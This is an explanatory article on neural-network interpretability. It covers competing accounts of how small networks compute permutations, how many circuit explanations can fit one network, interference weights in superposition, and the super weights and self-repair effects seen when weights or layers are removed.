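A permutation is a way of rearranging a set of items. Five items have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single permutation. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to name that single permutation given the other two. Each hidden neuron adds a number for the first input to a number for the second and applies ReLU. The result raises or lowers the score of every possible answer.

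Mathematicians often study permutations through representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each permutation $a$ in such a way that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The simplest useful one, called the sign representation, assigns just 1 or −1. The "standard" one for five items uses matrices with four rows and four columns. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ in its embeddings, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each answer $c$ by

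$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$. The score is highest when the three matrices multiply to the identity, which happens when $c = ab$.

A good deal of evidence supported this explanation. Scores calculated from just the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores, and removing the rest did not harm performance. The embedding matrices had a rank of only 17 out of a possible 120, exactly enough for the 16 entries of a standard matrix plus the sign. The hidden neurons also fell into groups, one for each representation.

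With other starting weights, networks again used representations, but often different ones, and learned them in a different order. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, the idea that networks follow shared principles, and against strong universality, the idea that they all learn the same features and circuits.

#### A second reading of the same network

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. Many neurons took only a few distinct values before ReLU. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as all the permutations that send item 1 to position 5, and each of these neurons had a nearly constant value within each coset of some subgroup.

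One of their examples works like this. The first permutation moves item 1 to some position $j$, and the second moves whatever is at some position $k$ to position 5. Item 1 therefore ends up at position 5 exactly when $j = k$. The neuron's weights assign these numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for $j$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number for $k$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

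The total is zero only when $j = k$. If $j$ is 2 and $k$ is 4, the total is 4 and the neuron is active, which rules out position 5. If $j$ is 4 and $k$ is 2, the total is −4 and ReLU sets it to zero, so a second neuron with all the signs reversed is needed for that case. Twenty-five such checks, one for each item and position, are enough to identify any permutation of five items.

Stander and colleagues found this sort of structure in over 99% of neurons across 228 networks. In 126 of the 128 networks trained on five items, removing the neurons that lacked it left accuracy unchanged. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which would let one neuron replace the pair. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, and they argue that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this. Except for the sign representation, they found no evidence that the network looked up or multiplied matrices.

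#### How both could be right and incomplete

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, went back to the weights and asked how the neurons fit together. In the standard representation, there are five evenly spaced vectors that every permutation merely shuffles among themselves. Wu and colleagues found that a complete circuit has a neuron, or several that act as one, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. When the network receives $x$ and $y$, the score for an answer $z$ comes to

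$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} \left(b^T \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b'\right) \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(a^T(b - b')\right)$$

where $b$ and $b'$ run over the five vectors and $a$ is a fixed vector. For the right answer, the matrix in the middle is the identity. The largest values of $b^T b'$ are then the ones where $b$ and $b'$ are the same vector, and in those cases ReLU gives zero, so they cost nothing. For a wrong answer, the matrix lines up some $b'$ with a different $b$, and the score usually suffers.

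Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had each correctly described a property of individual neurons, but neither group had worked out how the neurons combine to determine the answer. Wu and colleagues prove that a single list of embedding weights has the structure they describe exactly when it has both properties. Their account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The standard representation needs 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

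To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues converted them into proofs about accuracy. They used an account to build an idealised network, worked out the margin by which it scores each right answer above the wrong ones, and calculated how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds the possible error, the real network must be right. Over 100 networks, the proofs based on their own account guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4% and took about a third as long as running every input. The proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network, because that account doesn't specify the exact values of the weights and a proof has to assume the worst case for anything unspecified.

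The guarantees average 50.4%, but they are close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks that failed actually deviate from the account. In some, for example, the vector $a$ wasn't the same for all pairs. But all 100 networks had both of the properties that the earlier researchers had reported, so those properties can't show which networks Wu and colleagues understand.

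Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account was false, and the results went in the same direction. So although the original experiments could have refuted the account, their results weren't strong evidence for it. The 0% guarantee isn't strong evidence against it either, since, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a cleverer proof based on the account might have given a higher guarantee.

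### How many explanations fit one network?

If researchers can disagree about a network with one hidden layer, there may be no single right explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute "exclusive or". The network contained 85 circuits that each gave the right answers on their own. On average, a circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. Méloux and colleagues also started from two possible algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to the network's neurons. All 159 passed the usual test of changing a step and checking that the output changes as predicted.

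As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because it left fewer neurons to spare. The raw totals probably exaggerate the problem, because they count two circuits as different even if one only has an extra connection that does nothing. But the two algorithms really are different, and both passed.

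Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report something similar in GPT-2. They searched for small sets of connections that could complete sentences like the one about Mary and John when all other connections were set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500, and shared 96. Both chose the right name every time. They later found a set of three connections that also worked and, for each of the three, another set that worked without it.

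Chen and colleagues conclude that many separate mechanisms support the task during normal operation, but one of their results is a reason for caution. When they removed the first set of connections and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though it still had 1,193 of the 1,289 connections in the second set. Either the 96 connections the two sets share matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes with the second set. As with the pruned random transformers, the full model doesn't necessarily use a set of connections that can perform the task alone.

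The choice of test also affects the results. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with ones from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of large parts, such as whole attention heads, with circuits made of neurons. The large parts were much the same across examples of a task, but removing them damaged other tasks just as badly. Removing neurons mostly damaged the intended task, but the neurons mostly differed from one example to the next.

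There is also some evidence of stability. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists non-uniqueness among the field's open problems, but it also cites research in which Google's Gemma 2B used very similar circuits to make verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities but always make the same predictions, and few people worry about which is the true one. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could take the same attitude toward explanations of it. But rival explanations of a network, unlike the two formulations, may agree only on the inputs that someone has tested, which for the "exclusive or" network were zeros and ones with a little noise added.

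## Why can a large weight be useless or harmful?

Rescaling can make a weight large without changing what a network does. Even without rescaling, a weight's size can be misleading, because its effect also depends on the network's input.

### A large weight on an empty channel

Neuroscientists ran into a simple version of this problem with brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, addressed researchers who train a classifier to tell two mental states apart and then look at its weights to see which parts of the brain are involved. Suppose one sensor picks up the signal they want plus a strong heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly:

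| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Heartbeat | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Sensor 1 (both) | 4 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Sensor 2 (heartbeat only) | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Sensor 1 − sensor 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

So the best decoder has weights of 1 and −1. Someone who read only those weights might conclude that the signal is equally strong at both sensors, even though it never reaches the second one.

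A classifier can even give the larger weight to the channel with no signal. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two mental states differ in the first channel but not in the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Alone, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the mental state, and the second has 0.04. The best classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who used weights like these to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

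For linear models, Haufe and colleagues offer a correction, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the channels. Covariance measures how much two channels vary together. For the four readings above, it is just the average of their products:

$$\begin{pmatrix}10&9\\9&9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The corrected numbers, 1 and 0, show how strongly the signal appears at each sensor. Calculating them requires the recordings as well as the weights.

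The second weight is useful despite the zero. Without it, the decoder would output sensor 1 unchanged and get the sign wrong on readings 2 and 3. A measure designed to show where a signal is can give the wrong answer about what a decoder needs, and vice versa.

### How superposition creates useless connections

Some large weights are useless, and superposition is the most likely cause. Virtual weights, the products of the matrices between two distant parts of a network, help show why. Every entry in the word-by-word grids of Elhage and colleagues is a virtual weight.

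In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small models to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. With five features and two numbers, a model whose features were usually present stored the two most important ones in directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were rare, the model stored more than two by letting their directions overlap.

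Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, an arrangement that such models do learn. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees, so the virtual weights from each input feature to each output feature are:

| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| To 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
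| To 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| To 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| To 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

The model only has to copy each feature, so the ideal table would have 1s on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The 20 entries off the diagonal are interference weights, which exist only because the features share dimensions. Some are nearly as large as the entries on the diagonal.

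These weights usually do no damage. If the model subtracts 0.31 from every output and then applies ReLU, an input with only feature 1 gives 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, each lowers the other's output enough that ReLU sets both to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each and comes out at 0.31 after the subtraction, even though it is absent from the input.

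This adds little to the training loss because two features rarely appear together. If each feature appears independently in 2% of inputs, a given pair appears together in only 0.04%. Training also can't fix one bad virtual weight by itself, because all 25 are computed from ten stored numbers, two for each feature. Moving feature 3 away from feature 1 would also change feature 3's connection to every other feature.

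Overlap is sometimes useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a model can arrange them so that the interference reinforces the signal. If features 1 and 2 usually appeared together, the 0.31 between them would help both.

Language models can't avoid overlap at the output. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that Llama 3 8B has a stream of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, so the directions for different tokens can't all be at right angles. It adds that interference harmless on ordinary inputs may still matter, because an attacker can design an input that activates features in combinations that natural data never produces. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 would be such a combination.

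### Telling real weights from interference

The pentagon is an easy case because we know what the model is supposed to do. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied larger models whose intended behavior is also known. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like those a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Their first model copied 100 features through 20 numbers. When they trained it twice from different random seeds, the real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. A reader could have told most of the real weights from the interference weights by size alone. However, in the language model features that first made the researchers suspect interference, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size.

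They therefore built a harder version, in which 128 features pass through 16 numbers and the model has to learn

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

where $v$ is a constant and $A$ is a random matrix with mostly zero entries. Only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections are real. The real and interference weights in the trained model now overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and the value it would have had without superposition. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply to large models. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible pairs, and the second definition requires removing each connection in turn.

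It may not be possible to split every weight neatly into a real part and noise. Suppose one number stores two features, one as positive values and the other as negative values, and the model has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding up the weights that each feature would need on its own gives 4, which would quadruple them instead.

#### Counting how often two features meet

Checking whether the two ends of a connection are ever active together takes less computation. Anthropic researchers first tried this while tracing circuits in larger language models. They found that many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. These weights made it hard to draw one map of the model's connections for all inputs. According to Olah and colleagues, this was the main reason Anthropic turned to attribution graphs,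 which trace how features produce an answer to one prompt.

The circuit-tracing researchers multiplied each virtual weight by a statistic about the data. Write $V$ for the virtual weight, $x$ for the activation of the feature it comes from, and $y$ for the activation of the feature it goes to. Expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

$$V \times \mathbb{E}\left[x \text{ where } y > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0\right]$$

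and a second version, TWERA, gives more importance to inputs on which the target is strongly active:

$$V \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[xy]}{\mathbb{E}[y]}$$

A virtual weight of 5 has an ERA of zero if its two features never coactivate, while a weight of 0.5 has an ERA of 0.1 if its features coactivate on 10% of inputs and the first has a value of 2 when they do. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) applies much the same idea to the features that researchers extract from activations. Its "effective interference" is the overlap between two features' directions, multiplied by how often they coactivate and by how strong they are when they do.

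These measures have the same weakness as Haufe's correction. If one feature suppresses another so strongly that the two are never active together, ERA scores the connection as zero, even though the connection is working as it should. A tiny weight can also score high just because the features it connects are often active together.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, tested several such measures on their own copy of the harder toy model, alongside their own method, which learns a score for each weight. Each training step keeps a random number of the highest-scoring weights, partly or wholly switches off the rest, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. This method and an existing one based on gradients both did far better than virtual weight size, ERA or TWERA.

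Arora and colleagues also object to removing weights one at a time, because several weights can have a joint effect that none has alone. When they kept only the weights their method ranked highest, the loss at some points fell below that of the full model. This is good evidence that the interference weights were harmful as a group, but it comes from an artificial task with a known answer. They also had to freeze the model's first matrix to reproduce the original behaviour, so the copy wasn't exact.

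### Every connection in a tiny language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a real language model with 2.9 million parameters. The model has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, a stream of 256 numbers, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, and left out normalisation so that they could write each path as a fixed product of matrices.

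For the MLP layer, they used a transcoder with 4,096 features and kept its errors as a separate correction. Then they multiplied out every direct connection between tokens, positions in the text, features and output scores. The sizes of the parts imply these totals, with each attention head counted separately:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to output score | 21.0 million |
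| Token or position to output score, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Feature to output score | 16.8 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions to attention score | 104.9 million |

That makes about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. With the correction included, the expanded model makes exactly the same predictions. But training could not set all these weights separately. For example, the 16.8 million direct connections from tokens to tokens all come from two tables containing a total of 2.1 million numbers.

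Turner and colleagues begin with the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model has to predict the final "E". The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". But all three also give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds them up.

Someone who read only the largest weights would see three wrong answers and might suspect a hidden reason for them. The strongest direct link from "IN" is to "utions", which looks even stranger. We need a way to measure what this link does to tell whether it reflects a useful fact about English or is just interference.

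#### Does a weight matter, and does it help?

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions. Let $a$ be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the tokens' scores on a given input, and $p$ the list of predicted probabilities. Then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[a^T F a\right], \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^T$$

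The formula approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. The average is over the training text, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the scores. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities.

For a weight $w$ that goes directly to the score of one token $j$, the formula becomes

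$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activation at the weight's starting point. Suppose $s$ is 1. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, which is 10,000 times as much. A large weight therefore does almost nothing if other parts of the model have already ruled out the token it favours.

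This approximation can fail for weights that suppress a token. Suppose a weight of −10 holds a token's probability down to 0.00001. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.0005, but removing the weight would raise the probability to about 0.18, and the true KL divergence is about 0.2. For connections that lead to features, Turner and colleagues avoid part of this problem by recalculating the feature's activation without the weight.

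*Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. For a direct connection to token $j$, the change in loss on one input is

$$\ln\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the same weight of 1 and probability of 0.2, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.865 when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.135 when another token is correct. So if the probability were always 0.2, the weight would help on average only if the token were correct more than 13.5% of the time. Most individual weights in the tiny model help on some tokens and hurt on others, and it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger.

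Both scores require running the model on text as well as reading its weights. Turner and colleagues ran the model on about 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness for every virtual weight. Measuring helpfulness for every weight was impractical, so they measured it only for selected weights and random samples, using a billion tokens for each sample. These measurements support claims about what the weights contribute on the text they used, and the scores could differ on other text.

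#### Four examples

The link from "IN" to "utions" has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the strongest links from "IN". Since the pair never occurs in the training text, the link can only make predictions worse. Sorting the links by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top and moves "E" up to second place, behind "T". The other top tokens are also pronounceable upper-case continuations of "IN". This case is especially convincing because both ends of the link are ordinary tokens, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the result.

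Ranking weights by size works well for a feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the opening bytes of Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". These weights are helpful, and ranking by effectiveness instead barely changes the list. So a reader who looks only at size will sometimes find the right connections, but can't tell when they have.

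A third feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights are for Arabic-script tokens, and these weights either do nothing useful or make the loss worse. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves these down the list, but the most harmful weights are still mixed in with helpful ones.

The fourth feature responds to line breaks in blocks of code that declare one variable or function after another, but its weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Their direct contribution and their contribution through attention nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount, so the large weights could wrongly suggest that the feature counts positions.

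Sorting by effectiveness instead brings up strong *negative* weights from other kinds of white space. Earlier pieces of code, such as "public" and ");", push the feature to activate through attention. This push is much the same at every white-space token, and the negative weights block it everywhere except at line breaks. As with the second sensor in Haufe's example, the weights that explain the result come from inputs where the feature hardly responds.

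### How much is left after filtering?

In a sample of 1,111 weights, Turner and colleagues found that the least effective ones had negligible helpful or harmful effects. Weights in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those at the top were all helpful. In each of the six kinds of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. They consider this natural because training strongly corrects errors in the most influential weights but does little to correct a weight that barely affects the output.

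They then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the unit for a loss calculated with natural logarithms.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The original loss of 3.38 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 29.4. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raises perplexity only to about 29.7, and removing 85% raises it to about 31.5. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every stage. In separate tests of each kind of connection, the only exception was negative weights from features to output scores, perhaps because the effectiveness formula underestimates suppression.

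These results show that most virtual weights are expendable, but the rest may still be too many to read. Fifty million weights is about 17 times the original model's parameter count. When Turner and colleagues cut the expanded model to 1% of its weights, roughly the size of the original, its predictions became much worse.

The researchers suspect that no other way of scoring individual weights will do much better. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and about 13% had no effect at all. Tens of percent remained even when the researchers counted only weights whose helpfulness was clearly above zero.

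Most of the helpful weights help very little, so counting them overstates the difficulty. Keeping 2.43% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, while preserving 99% would take 13.6%. But 2.43% is still about eight million weights, nearly three times the number in the original model. The harmful weights are numerous, but their total harm in the sample was only about 8% of the total help.

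Adding up helpfulness scores is risky, however, because each score comes from removing one weight while leaving the others in place. If two weights do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model needs at least one of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Learned scores like those of Arora and colleagues account for such combinations, but the evidence that they can filter out interference comes from the toy model, so it isn't clear how much they would shrink this model.

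#### A different set of parts

Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough and that the expanded model needs a better *basis*, meaning a better set of parts to connect. The same computation can take many weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose a model has learned that any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can be followed by any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Written as links between tokens, this rule takes a million weights, all of them helpful. With one part for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes 2,001 weights, with 1,000 into the first part, one between the two parts, and 1,000 out of the second.

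Scoring individual weights could not reveal that shorter description, because each of the million links helps. The tiny model's current parts could also be better, since several of its transcoder features respond to unrelated things and its attention heads probably do too. Other researchers are looking for better parts by training models whose weights are mostly zero or by splitting trained weights into new components.

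Turner and colleagues suggest using effectiveness and helpfulness to judge attempts to find a good basis. In such a basis, the great majority of weights would be useless or harmful, and the few others would be worth reading.

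## What do deleting and editing weights show about what they do?

Anthropic's researchers measured helpfulness in their tiny language model and found that most individual connections mattered very little. Some large language models, however, can't write sensible text without one particular weight.

### One weight among billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight to zero in Llama-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, and the model produced gibberish. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and its average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, roughly what guessing would give. When they instead kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than it, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

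Yu and colleagues call such weights super weights. They found super weights in every model family they examined, always in the matrix that writes an MLP layer's output to the stream. Most of the models had no more than three, and none had more than six. Super weights are usually in early layers, although OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has one in layer 24.

To find a super weight, one runs the model on a single prompt. Each number that an MLP layer adds to the stream is a sum over the layer's neurons:

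$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\, x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the value of neuron $k$, and $W_{jk}$ is the weight from that neuron to number $j$ in the stream. Yu and colleagues record the largest $x_k$ and the largest $y_j$ in each layer and look for a layer where both are far bigger than usual. In Llama-7B this is layer 2, where the large values are at neuron 7003 and stream number 3968. One product then dominates the sum, so $y_{3968} \approx W_{3968,7003}\, x_{7003}$, and $W_{3968,7003}$ is the super weight. They set it to zero and repeat the search until the very large values have mostly gone. They describe the method as data-free because it needs no dataset, but it requires running the model, and nobody could pick out the weight from the matrix alone.

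The huge value of $y_{3968}$ also helps explain the damage. Layers only add to the stream, so the value stays there through the rest of the model after layer 2 writes it. Its size and position are the same for every prompt. Yu and colleagues call it a super activation. Removing the super weight shrinks it by 75%.

To test whether the super activation accounts for the whole effect, the researchers removed the super weight and restored the super activation by hand. Average accuracy rose only to about 50%, recovering roughly 42% of what the model had lost, and perplexity was still 721. The weight also acts at every other position in the text, which may explain some of the remaining damage.

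Yu and colleagues also examined how removing the super weight changed Llama-7B's predictions. Without it, the model gave "the" about twice its usual probability, full stops five times and commas ten times. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress very common words. But a model that couldn't use its context for any reason would probably also predict common words, so the change may be a general effect of damage rather than a sign of the weight's specific function.

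### The largest weights are not the super weights

In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the removal experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They first checked whether the choice of prompt matters. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 passages they tried, so one prompt seems to be enough to find the main ones.

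They then removed weights from ten models. For five, they removed the weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. For the other five, they removed the two largest weights in the MLP output matrices. The accuracy column below is for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options each.

| Model | Weights removed | Chosen by | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
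| OLMo-1B | 2 | Spikes | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Spikes | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Spikes | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Spikes | 8.08 → too large to compute | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Spikes | 7.44 → too large to compute | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | Size | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Size | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
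| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Size | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | Size | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | Size | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

All five models in the top half collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose 3,663-fold. OLMo-7B's rose 4,400-fold, but it kept much of its accuracy. The test only requires a model to give the correct answer a higher probability than three fixed alternatives, which it can still do when it can no longer write coherent text.

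Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights aren't critical in all language models. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they never looked for spikes in the five models that were unaffected. Those models may have super weights that the size ranking missed, just as it would have missed the one in Llama-7B. A spike search takes one run per model, so this would be easy to check.

The experiment does give good evidence that a weight's size is a poor guide to how much damage removing it will do. Removing Qwen's largest weights did nothing, even though they are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 for OLMo-1B's. The rescaling Kim described is another reason to distrust size. If we multiply neuron 7003's value by 100 and divide all its output weights by 100, Llama-7B makes the same predictions. The super weight is then a hundredth of its former size, but removing it does just as much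 damage.

#### Training the important weights

Training only the few weights that matter this much can make a model worse. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 super weights on ARC-Easy and froze the rest of the model. OLMo-1B's accuracy fell from 60.65% to about 25%, the level of guessing, and OLMo-7B's also fell to about 25%. Training the weights next to them in the matrix as well didn't help. But training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers of OLMo-1B raised its accuracy to 64.18%.

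Their explanation is that a super weight multiplies a very large number, so a small change to it has a large effect on the output, which leads to further large changes. This seems plausible and suggests a lower learning rate might have done less harm, but they used the same rate throughout.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The random weights come from a single run on one model. The thousands of "super weights" can't be the same kind of weight as the two that Yu and colleagues found in OLMo-1B. Subramanian and colleagues say in one place that they chose these weights by ranking them by size, and in another that they searched for spikes. The result shows that training only certain prominent weights can wreck a model, but it's less clear which property of those weights is responsible.

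### Necessary for what?

A model fails without its super weight, so the weight is necessary, but it's much harder to say what the weight does. It multiplies neuron 7003's value and adds the result to stream number 3968. That describes only the arithmetic in one matrix and doesn't connect the weight to any subject, word or rule.

When Elhelo and Geva removed the capital-naming heads from Pythia 12B, the damage was selective, which is a good clue to what those heads do. Removing a super weight damages nearly everything at once, so it gives no such clue. A task can depend on a part that doesn't carry it out, as a spreadsheet's calculations depend on the computer's power cable.

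The size of the damage from deleting a weight shows how much the model depends on it. The pattern of the damage can also show what the weight is for, although even a clear pattern may reflect how the rest of the model reacts to the loss.

### When removal shows too little

Removing a part can also change the model's output little even when that part contributes a lot to it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The first, the direct effect, is how much the layer's output, multiplied by the unembedding table, raises the score of the model's top choice of next token. The second, measured by ablation, is how far the final score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt.

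When McGrath and colleagues ablated layers on 1,209 prompts about facts, most ablations did less damage than the layer's direct effect suggested. They should have done at least as much, because later layers also lose a source of information. When one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the top choice lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score.

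A simple system illustrates the problem. Suppose part A normally contributes 5 to the output, and part B contributes 5 if A is missing and nothing otherwise.

| | A contributes | B contributes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A removed | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B removed | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either part alone suggests that neither matters, although A normally does all the work.

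*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the same effect in single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, then the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. The paper found this in many heads in the later layers of several models. The amount of compensation varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

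Part of this repair comes from the arithmetic of normalisation, which divides the stream by a measure of its size. When removing a head makes the stream smaller, everything left in it is divided by a smaller number and so has a larger effect. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the stream's scaling factor 2% smaller. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, in many layers, normalisation alone makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

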